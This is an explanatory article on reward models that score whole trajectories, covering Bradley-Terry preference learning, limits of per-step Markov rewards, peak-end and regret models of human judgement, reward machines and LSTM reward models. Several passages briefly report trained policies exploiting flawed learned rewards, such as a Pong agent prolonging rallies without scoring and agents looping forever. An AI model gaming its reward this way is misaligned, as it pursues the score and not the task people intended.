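# Reward models that score whole trajectories, and how they use state and context

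## What a reward model scores: steps, trajectories and context

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high numbers. In a video game, the number can come from the game's score. Most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot has no such score, so researchers train a second system, called a reward model, to supply one. The reward model takes in a record of behaviour and returns a score, which developers use to train the first system and sometimes to check or rank its work.

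Reward models differ in how much of a trajectory they use to compute each score. The usual design scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Other designs let a step's score depend on what happened earlier, or give the whole trajectory a single score.

### States, actions and trajectories

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the standard reinforcement learning setting with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The temperature reading is the state, and switching the heater on or off is the action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A sensible policy turns the heater on whenever the reading is below 70. Training starts with a nearly random policy, which makes the temperature swing wildly, and over many attempts shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward.

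A step is one state and the action taken in it. For language models, a step can be a single token (a word or fragment of a word), a line of reasoning, or one turn with a tool such as a search engine. A trajectory is the ordered record of one attempt, (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_H, a_H), and its horizon, H, is the number of steps. A prefix is the part of a trajectory completed so far, and the history is all the states and actions up to the present step.

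OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one, but notes that the field's notation often uses "state" where "observation" would be more accurate. In practice, the state is whatever description of the situation the model receives at a given step, which may be incomplete. Missing information that affects the reward is called hidden state.

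The return is the total value of a trajectory. Many reinforcement learning methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. Training on human preferences usually omits the discount.

### The per-step sum and the Bradley-Terry formula

The standard way to compute a return from a reward model is to apply one function, r, to each step and add:

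G = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

A trajectory score can be a sum of per-step Markov rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action.

To learn r, researchers need human judgements, and people give more consistent answers when they compare two pieces of behaviour than when they put an absolute number on one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It assumes that every item has a positive strength and that a judge prefers item A to item B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a trajectory is the exponential of its return, the formula becomes:

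P(A preferred to B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B)))

Suppose a reward model for the thermostat subtracts half a point at each step for every degree between the reading and 70. Trajectory A has readings of 68, 69 and 70, which earn −1, −0.5 and 0, a return of −1.5. Trajectory B has readings of 67, 68 and 70, which earn −1.5, −1 and 0, a return of −2.5. The returns differ by 1, so the formula predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

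Training compares that prediction with the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, which is about 0.31 if the person picked A and about 1.31 if the person picked B. When the penalty is large, training raises the model's return for the preferred trajectory and lowers its return for the other. The label doesn't show which of the three readings mattered, so the model must learn this from many comparisons in which the same states appear alongside different ones.

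Lambert points out that the formula uses only the difference between the two trajectories' returns, so adding the same constant to both returns changes nothing. Adding a constant to every step's reward also changes nothing if the trajectories are equally long. If they aren't, the longer trajectory's return changes more, so the difference changes too.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this design into deep learning. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons in small or hand-simplified problems. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and ran three processes at the same time. A policy acted to maximise the summed output of the current reward model, people compared pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, and training continually adjusted the reward model to fit their choices.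 The clips lasted one to two seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks.

With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning trained on the true reward in the robot tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a hand-written reward, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

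Some of their adjustments affect how far the formula can be trusted. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes err even when one clip is far better. In the thermostat example, this assumption lowers the predicted 73% to about 71%. They also kept collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the policy's behaviour changed in ways that the reward model had not been trained to judge. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. This is a failure of coverage, the degree to which the training data include the behaviour that the reward model later has to score.

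This design is still a common starting point. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and a reward on single state-action pairs, and adds written reasons to the comparisons.

### Labels, sums and information

Descriptions of reward models often conflate three decisions: what people label, how the model computes a trajectory's score, and what information it has when scoring.

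A step label is feedback on one step, such as "this line of the proof is wrong", while an outcome label is feedback on a whole trajectory, such as "the proof is wrong" or "I prefer the left clip". *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, finds that trajectory preferences are the most common kind, since an expert can watch the whole attempt and see how it came out. Judging a single action is harder because the expert has to foresee its long-term consequences.

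A reward model trained on outcome labels can still score each step separately and sum those scores over the trajectory. Christiano and colleagues used labels on whole clips to train a function of one step at a time. The same approach works with numerical labels. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (2022) studies a learner that gets one number at the end of each trajectory, which is the sum of step rewards the learner never observes. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fit such hidden step rewards by choosing the function r whose sum over each trajectory comes closest, in squared error, to that trajectory's label.

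A trajectory's score need not be the sum of its step scores, even when each step score depends on that step alone. Ren and Xie also analyse an "all-success" objective, in which each step earns 1 or 0 and the trajectory's value is the product. If four of five steps succeed, the value is 0, whereas a sum would give 4. A trajectory-level reward model is one whose trajectory score need not be a per-step sum, whatever kind of label it was trained on.

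Designers must also decide how much context to give the reward model, meaning everything it receives beyond the current step, including the history, the task instruction and any evidence about the environment. Christiano and colleagues write their reward as a function of one observation and one action, but they add in a footnote that the Atari version used the preceding four observations, and that a recurrent network (one that carries a memory forward from step to step) could take in the whole sequence. They also limited the context that people considered, asking Atari labellers to judge only what happened in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left. This brings people's answers closer to what a function of a few frames can reproduce, but it discards any opinion they had about how the agent got there.

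In language models, an outcome reward model scores a finished answer, and a process reward model scores the intermediate steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides the field this way. In the definition that *VeriGate* (2026) uses, a process reward model scores each step after receiving the original prompt and all the reasoning so far, along with the step itself. Lambert describes how developers train some outcome reward models by copying an answer's single label, "correct" or "incorrect", onto every token and training the model to predict it at each one.

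### The key and the treasure

A small navigation task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the role of history and will serve as the running example. An agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. At each of 100 steps, it can move up, down, left or right by 0.1, or stay put, and a little random noise disturbs its position. One rectangle near the bottom of the square is the key zone, and another near the top is the treasure zone. Once the agent enters the key zone, it has the key for the rest of the attempt. Each step in the treasure zone earns a reward of 1 if the agent has the key, and all other steps earn 0.

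The state includes the agent's horizontal and vertical position but not whether it has collected the key. An attempt that collects the key and then spends 80 steps in the treasure zone has a return of 80, while one that goes straight to the treasure and stays there for 90 steps without the key has a return of 0. The same action in the same position is worth 1 in the first attempt and 0 in the second, so no sum of rewards based only on position and action can reproduce the returns.

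### Four forms of trajectory score

The designs in the literature take four forms, each of which drops a restriction of the one before. The most restricted is the per-step sum, G = Σ r(s_t, a_t). On the key task, it must assign the same reward to standing still in the middle of the treasure zone whether or not the agent has the key.

Early and colleagues add a memory, h:

G = Σ r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

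The function δ updates the memory after each action, and the reward then depends on the state, the action and the updated memory. In the key task, the memory h starts at 0, becomes 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays at 1. The reward is h inside the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere. A reward model of this form has to learn the memory's update rule and starting value as well as the reward. Early and colleagues train theirs only on the returns of whole trajectories.

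This is one version of a history-dependent, or non-Markovian, reward. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general definition, in which the reward at step t is a function of every observation and action up to t, and the return is still the sum of the rewards. Whether a reward is non-Markovian also depends on how the state is described. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) explains that adding a suitable memory to the state makes the reward Markov again. One extra bit is enough for the key task, but in a real application the hard part is knowing which bit to add.

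The memory can represent the environment or something in the mind of the person judging, such as a mood soured by earlier events or the habit of rating an experience by its most intense moment and its end. Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same either way. Their one condition is that the memory follows events without influencing them. The key meets this condition because holding the key changes what the treasure is worth but not where the agent can move.

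Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question a further assumption of the standard design, that people give every moment equal weight. They put a weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula:

G = Σ w_t · r_t

Here r_t depends on the history up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the entire segment that the person watched, including what came after t. For example, a dramatic fall near the end can lower the weight of the competent walking before it. If all the weights equal 1 and each r_t depends only on its own state and action, the formula reduces to the standard one. A drawback of the more flexible formula is that the weights can't be computed until the segment ends.

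The least restricted form is a single function of the whole trajectory, G = R(τ), which need not break down into steps. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses this form and treats the per-step sum as a special case. It also allows any increasing function to turn a difference in scores into a probability of preference, with Bradley-Terry as the common choice. With Markov rewards, some best policy needs only the current state, but with a reward over the whole trajectory, the best policy generally depends on history. For example, an agent halfway between the two zones should go down if it lacks the key and up if it has it, so its position alone does not determine the best move.

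In theory, the three more general forms can express the same returns. If the horizon is fixed and the memory h can store the entire history, a reward function can give 0 at every step but the last, then give the value of the whole trajectory. The forms differ in how useful they are for training a policy. A reward with a compact memory gives a usable number after each action. A model of the least restricted form gives only a single score for the whole trajectory, so the training method has to work out how much each action contributed to the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

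## What a sum of per-step rewards cannot represent

A sum of per-step rewards gives a training method a number for every action, but it can reproduce only some of the judgements a person might make about a trajectory. A two-step version of the key task shows this limit.

### A two-step proof

At each step, the agent chooses the key zone (K) or the treasure zone (T), which gives four possible trajectories. KT collects the key and then reaches the treasure, so it should score 1, and the other three should score 0.

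Suppose a reward model has one fixed reward for each zone, r(K) and r(T), and adds them without a discount. Then KT and TK both total r(K) + r(T), so the successful trajectory always scores the same as the one that visits the zones in the wrong order.

A more generous design has a separate table of rewards for each step, r_1 and r_2. KT and TK can now differ, but a limit remains:

| Trajectory | Wanted score | Total from the two tables | Closest possible sum |
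|---|---|---|---|
| KT | 1 | r_1(K) + r_2(T) | 0.75 |
| TK | 0 | r_1(T) + r_2(K) | −0.25 |
| KK | 0 | r_1(K) + r_2(K) | 0.25 |
| TT | 0 | r_1(T) + r_2(T) | 0.25 |

The totals for KT and TK together contain the same four numbers as the totals for KK and TT together. Whatever the tables hold,

G(KT) + G(TK) = G(KK) + G(TT)

The desired scores would make the left side 1 and the right side 0, so no sum can produce them. A discount factor doesn't help, because it only rescales the second table. Multiplying the step scores would work here, because in a product the effect of one step's score can depend on another's. For example, K could score 1 and T 0 at the first step, and the reverse at the second.

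The last column shows the sum with the smallest squared error. It still ranks KT first, so an agent that found the best trajectory under it would behave correctly. But it scores TT half a point above TK, although both should score zero, and a policy that has not yet learned to fetch the key would train on that false difference.

### When a ranking fails too

The proof above asks for exact scores, and often a designer needs only the right ranking. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that rankings can be out of reach as well. They consider three ways in which a designer might define a task:

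- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example one that puts reaching a goal within thirty steps above reaching only a halfway point.

For each definition, there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward can express. The paper's smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The acceptable trajectories are 12 and 21, and the unacceptable ones are 11 and 22. The same algebra as before gives G(12) + G(21) = G(11) + G(22), so the two acceptable trajectories can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The argument for policies is similar. Under a Markov reward, an action that is best in one state is best there regardless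 of what the agent does in the other state. So if policies 12 and 21 are both optimal, both actions are optimal in both states, and 11 and 22 are optimal too. Changing the discount factor or the transition rules does not help.

A more familiar case is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, when the state contains only the agent's position. The agent may choose any of the four directions as long as it doesn't change direction later, but a reward based on a single position and move can't reflect whether it has.

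Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists and reports when none does. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies and their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. For each policy on the list, compute how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards and added up.
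3. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and put them above every neighbour by the widest possible margin.
4. If the margin is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Checking only the neighbours is enough because any bad policy can turn into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in one state. If the optimal policy is acceptable, that series has to pass through a neighbour. The neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy, and the bad policy is no better than the neighbour. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

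Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. In most of the tests, the environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies that always take the same action in a given state. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could not express all of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The share was higher under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they all have higher value than the unacceptable ones. The environments were tiny and the tasks random, and Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may not hold elsewhere, but the result shows that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived examples.

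### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Random sets of policies give little information about the tasks people care about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three families of practical tasks and conclude that a Markov reward can express almost none of these tasks.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. A weaker standard would require it only to make one chosen policy optimal, which a Markov reward can always do if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They reject this standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

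One family of such tasks involves several objectives. Suppose a courier delivers one parcel at each step, to the north or south side of a town, and wants to maximise deliveries to whichever side gets fewer. Over two steps, north-south and south-north score 1, while north-north and south-south score 0. No sum of per-step rewards can produce these scores, as the example with actions 1 and 2 showed. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can represent several objectives only when the designer's ranking is equivalent to ranking by a fixed weighted sum of them.

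Even a model that scores whole trajectories cannot represent some of these objectives. Skalse and Abate define the worst-served objective using each side's average over many attempts. A courier who tosses a coin to decide which side gets both parcels delivers an average of one parcel to each side. Under this definition that is a good result, although every individual trajectory scores 0.

A sum of per-step rewards also cannot represent attitudes to risk. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 5.5, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the gamble. Economists model caution by applying a function to the total that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The average square root is about 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble, so the safe policy now scores higher.

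Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce returns transformed in this way. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory identically, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. For example, if each of two steps earns 0 or 4, the possible totals are 0, 4, 4 and 8, and their square roots are 0, 2, 2 and 2.83. If these square roots were sums of per-step rewards, the first and last would add up to the same amount as the middle two, but 0 + 2.83 does not equal 2 + 2. The theorem assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is nearly always true in practice. It also covers trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment, so a designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes find an exception.

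The last family, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. The paper's example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting state. An ordinary reward is enough in any one known environment, because the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment. Letting the reward depend on a longer history does not solve this, because a robot could make the same moves through the same rooms in a building where the doors open from both sides and in one where they lock behind it. To score whether the robot followed the instruction, a reward model needs evidence about the building as well as a record of the robot's path.

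### Whether people judge by adding up

Early and colleagues point out that a sum of per-step rewards also treats the person labeling a clip as judging each moment independently and giving every judgment equal weight, even though people watch a clip from start to finish. Psychologists have tested a similar idea about memory, and much of their evidence contradicts it.

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis, describes one of the experiments that first demonstrated the rule. In one trial, participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most found less painful but still painful. They then chose which trial to repeat. Under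 the rule, they would choose the longer trial, because it has the same worst moment and a milder end.

A sum of per-step rewards is higher for the longer trial only if the extra 30 seconds have a positive total reward. A reward model that uses such a sum to fit a preference for the longer trial would therefore assign positive reward to mild pain, and a policy trained on it would be rewarded for prolonging that pain.

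Experiments with film are closer to labelling clips. *From Experience to Memory* recounts a 1993 study in which people moved a slider to report their feelings during short, plotless films and rated each film afterwards. A weighted average of the peak and the end was among the best predictors of the later ratings. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* adds that people gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had used the slider, so using it probably didn't create the effect.

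*Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar pattern for a demanding mental task. The total of people's ratings during the task did not predict how much effort or discomfort they remembered, but the average, peak and end ratings each helped to predict it. The finding about totals matters less for reward models that compare clips of equal length, because the total and the average rank such clips in the same order. The separate influence of the peak and the end is still a problem for these models.

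*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak-end rule weakens after roughly three to seven weeks and poorly predicts how people rate whole days. The best predictor of those ratings was the average feeling weighted by how long it lasted, and endings hardly counted. Labellers answer soon after watching, so the weakening over time shouldn't matter much. But a clip of a simulated robot probably stirs less feeling than icy water does, and labellers judge the robot's behaviour, while the studies' participants rated their own experience. The studies give good reason to doubt that people judge an experience by simply adding up its moments, but they don't establish that labellers follow the peak-end rule.

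To follow the rule, a reward model needs to store only the highest value so far and the latest one. Early and colleagues argue that the reward model has to include the bias whether or not an agent should pursue the biased rating, a question they leave open. An agent that did pursue it might concentrate on one excellent moment and a strong finish and neglect the rest.

### Judging a segment against what was possible

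In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose instead that people compare what the agent did with the best it could have done from the same states.

Let V\*(s) be the highest return that an agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the highest it can expect if it starts with action a. The difference, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the advantage of the action. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the total amount by which its actions fell short:

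regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A\*(s_t, a_t)

If actions have predictable results, regret simplifies to the value of the starting state minus both the rewards earned and the value of the final state. The probability of a preference follows the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of the return.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the idea with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The rewards within the clips sum to 0 for the first and −1 for the second, so the first scores higher. But the first has a regret of 100, because the car started safe and ended facing a crash, while the second has a regret of 0, because the car could not have avoided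 the scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

To test the account, they taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, including what everything on it was worth, and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss, using the same negative logarithm as in training, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. Regret therefore explains the choices better than the sum does, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, the values of the start and end states still helped to predict people's choices.

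They also learned rewards from these preferences. The regret account produced near-optimal policies more often with few labels, but both accounts did so every time with many. The regret account's main advantage in this game was therefore that it needed fewer labels.

Regret requires more knowledge than a sum of rewards does, because the judge must know what the best action would have been. But regret is still a sum over steps, and each term depends only on the current state and action, so the limit in the two-step proof still applies. If the state omits the key, regret computed from that state can't account for it either.

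The way people judge routes can also change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned people to different versions of the labelling task. Showing people each route's summed reward or its regret moved their choices towards whichever quantity they saw. Teaching them to calculate either quantity had a similar effect in the same game. In a new game, training in the sum still influenced choices but training in regret did not, possibly because the harder calculation had tired people. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. How well a reward model fits human judgement therefore depends partly on the instructions and the screen that labellers see.

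### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, a developer who uses the standard formula learns the advantage instead of a reward. This is because the formula fits whichever function of a state and action, summed over a clip, best explains people's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers then use the advantage as a reward.

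If the advantage estimate is perfect, using it as a reward does little harm. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the same policies remain optimal. Training is also faster than with the true reward, because each action's reward already reflects its later consequences. But most of that training is unnecessary, since the agent could choose the action with the highest estimated advantage.

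The problems come from errors in the estimate, particularly in tasks that can end early. In a task where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because it wastes that step and the one needed to undo it, and stepping back has an advantage of 0. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, so the error can't be detected from the labels. But the round trip now earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so an agent that maximises the total will go back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal.

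An error in the opposite direction can give every loop a negative total reward, which pushes the agent to end the attempt even when the best policy is to keep going. In 1,080 test runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the most rewarding loop's total predicted well whether treating the estimate as a reward would help or hurt. They reduced the problem by adding clips that continue after an attempt has ended, with nothing further happening. This moved the estimate for the best action in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest estimate avoids the problem entirely, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which action has the highest one.

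They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on comparisons of single responses, then train the chatbot to maximise the score of each response, ignoring the rest of the conversation. In a conversation with many turns, this is a strange way to use a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the response's effect on later turns.

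### Adding the history to the state

Defenders of the per-step sum can reply that the limitation comes from an incomplete state, because adding a suitable memory to the state makes a history-dependent reward Markov again.

The reply is mathematically correct, and the addition to the state is often small, like the single bit in the key task. For the instruction to keep going in one direction, the state only needs to add the agent's previous move. For the cautious agent, the state can include the total earned so far, and each step's reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. Two steps that earn 4 each then get rewards of 2 and 0.83, which add up to the required 2.83. But the reply doesn't cover every case in this section. History can't show whether a door would have opened from the other side, or turn an average over many attempts into a property of one attempt.

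Storing the whole history spares designers from having to work out which facts to add, but the number of possible histories multiplies with every step:

| Steps so far | Histories with two choices per step | Histories with five choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 9.8 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 95 trillion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 7.9 × 10^69 |

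The last column matches the five moves of the original key task. It leaves out the random noise in the agent's position, which would add many more histories. By comparison, the bit for the key only doubles the number of states, however long the attempt lasts.

Abel and colleagues question whether rewards that can depend on the past in any way are reasonable to learn, because the difficulty grows this steeply with the length of the history. In a long task, almost every complete history occurs only once, so if a table has a separate entry for each, almost nothing learned from one attempt can be used in the next. Abel and colleagues also ask whether the state would have to change to keep the reward Markov. In the key task, it would have to change for both the policy and the reward model.

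Their objection is strongest against a model that treats every history as a separate case. It is weaker when a few facts about the past determine the reward, as in the key task, if a model can learn from labelled trajectories which facts to remember.

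## Reward models that use the history of a trajectory

A designer who knows which facts about the past determine the reward can specify by hand what the memory should store. Otherwise, a model has to learn this from labelled trajectories.

### Reward machines

A reward machine stores its memory as a position in a small flow chart. The chart has a fixed list of stages, including a starting stage, and a set of labels, which are true-or-false facts about the environment such as "the agent is in the key zone". After every action, one rule uses the current stage and the labels to choose the next stage, and another uses them to set the reward. Two stages are enough for the key task:

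| Current stage | Agent's location | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Key zone | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Anywhere else | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Treasure zone | Has key | 1 |
| Has key | Anywhere else | Has key | 0 |

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without meeting an obstacle. The reward machine for this task has four stages: no coffee yet, carrying coffee, failed and finished. If the agent receives the stage along with its ordinary state, the reward becomes Markov. A person can check the machine's whole memory by reading a diagram of the stages.

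A reward machine depends on correct labels. Suppose a faulty sensor reports an obstacle in the cell with the coffee. A robot that fetches and delivers the coffee earns a true reward of 1, but the reward machine moves to "failed" when the robot reaches the coffee and outputs 0 from then on. In the full example, the sensor also reports coffee and offices where there are none, so no reward machine can reproduce the true rewards.

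Verginis and colleagues' algorithm learns the labels, the reward machine and the policy together. It keeps a probability for every label in every location and updates it after each sensor reading. It also keeps a provisional reward machine, revises it using the rewards the agent receives, and trains a policy on the current version. They prove that the algorithm eventually finds a correct reward machine and a policy that completes the task. The proof assumes that the label estimates eventually become more likely right than wrong, and that each attempt is long enough to explore the environment.

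The agent in this work still receives a true reward after every step, and someone has to supply the list of possible labels. A developer who has only ratings of whole trajectories has neither the per-step rewards nor the list.

### Learning a memory from returns

Early and colleagues learn from the returns of whole trajectories. They fit the reward function r, the starting memory and the rule that updates the memory h together, by minimising the squared error over all trajectories:

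Σ_i [ G_i − Σ_t r(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, h_{i,t+1}) ]²

Here G_i is the label of trajectory i. The labels don't show what the memory should contain or which steps earned the reward.

Learning a reward model from labels on whole trajectories is a form of multiple instance learning, an established problem in which each label belongs to a bag of items and the items' own labels are hidden. The trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. The simplest methods treat the items as independent and ignore their order, so they can't distinguish fetching the key before the treasure from fetching it afterwards. Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps and discards. They considered transformers a less natural fit because a transformer relates steps to one another directly and doesn't carry a memory forward.

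They compare four models. Each turns every state and action into a list of features and ends with a small output network that produces a number.

- The per-step network has no memory. It scores each step alone and adds the scores, as in the standard design.
- The final-memory model runs an LSTM over the trajectory and predicts the return from the memory at the end.
- The step-reward model predicts a reward from the memory after each step and adds the rewards.
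- The skip-connection model also adds predicted step rewards, but its output network receives the features of the current step as well as the memory. The memory then only has to hold information about the past.

The final-memory model doesn't produce step rewards, so Early and colleagues calculate them afterwards. They feed the memory after each step into the output network to get a predicted return so far, g_t, and treat the change since the previous step as the reward, r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}. These differences always add up to the final prediction:

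(g_1 − 0) + (g_2 − g_1) + … + (g_H − g_{H−1}) = g_H

The training loss depends only on the final prediction, g_H, so the earlier predictions can take almost any value. For a four-step trajectory with a return of 1, predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Predictions of 40, −25, 10 and 1 fit the label equally well but give step rewards of 40, −65, 35 and −9. In the navigation tasks, every training trajectory had 100 steps, so the loss never depended on predictions made at earlier steps, such as step 37.

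In the step-reward and skip-connection models, the predicted rewards are part of the sum that training compares with the label. A wrong step reward is therefore likely to cause an error in some trajectory's return, which training can correct.

### Five tasks with hidden information

Early and colleagues tested the models on the key task and four others. Three of them use the same square and the same 100-step limit:

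- In Timer, each step in the treasure zone costs 1 during the first 50 steps and earns 1 after that.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- In Charger, each step in a charging zone raises the value of the treasure by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1.

The state contains only the agent's position, so the time, the treasure's location and the charge are all hidden. The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft. The craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover, all within 500 steps.

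A formula calculated every label, so none of these results involve human judgement. For the four tasks in the square, the researchers generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000 per task, limiting how many could have the same kind of outcome. Random actions almost never land a spacecraft, so for Lunar Lander they used trajectories from agents that were being trained on the true reward. They also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two would be enough. A developer with an unfamiliar task would not have the true reward or know how much memory was enough.

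The table gives each model's mean squared error on unseen trajectories, first for returns and then for step rewards. The Lunar Lander figures are on different scales from those in the other rows.

| Task | Per-step network | Final-memory model | Step-reward model | Skip-connection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.15 / 101.8 | 7.31 / 0.263 | 0.61 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.2 / 0.068 | 13.0 / 3.03 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 5.31 / 0.026 |
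| Key | 7.76 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.39 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.78 / 0.025 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 0.13 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 / 7.48 | 0.42 / 120.2 | 1.22 / 9.34 | 0.50 / 7.37 |

The per-step network predicted returns worst on every task. The final-memory model predicted them best on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards were often very inaccurate. On Timer, its step-reward error was about 470 times that of the per-step network, which has no memory. The skip-connection model had the lowest step-reward error on all five tasks, although its lead on Lunar Lander was too small to mean much.

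The Lunar Lander figures also leave out failed runs. Early and colleagues trained each model ten times and reported the best five. Most of the discarded runs had stopped improving at a return error of about 2.1, close to the per-step network's. Models that stalled tended to predict more negative step rewards, which don't occur in this task, and larger positive rewards to compensate. The researchers had already used their knowledge of the true reward to change the output network to discourage negative predictions.

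A simpler test confirms that the per-step network fails because information is missing. Each item has a value that counts only when a switch is on. The per-step network works when the items include the switch's position. It fails when they show only whether the switch has just been pressed, because the position must then be inferred from all the earlier presses. The LSTM models still work in that case.

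### Passing the memory to the policy

At each step, Early and colleagues' reward model updates its learned memory and uses it to calculate the reward. The agent receives the same memory attached to its ordinary state, because the best action can depend on the history too. This makes the reward Markov for the agent, so standard reinforcement learning applies.

The researchers evaluated the trained policies by the true reward. Policies trained with the skip-connection model performed most like those trained with both the true reward and the true hidden information. Agents that received the true reward but not the hidden information did poorly, so an accurate reward is not enough when the policy's inputs don't show which situation it is in.

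On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned reward and memory ended up with better policies than those trained with the true reward and memory. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection model earned about 200 points from hovering, while those trained with the other two LSTM models almost never learned to hover.

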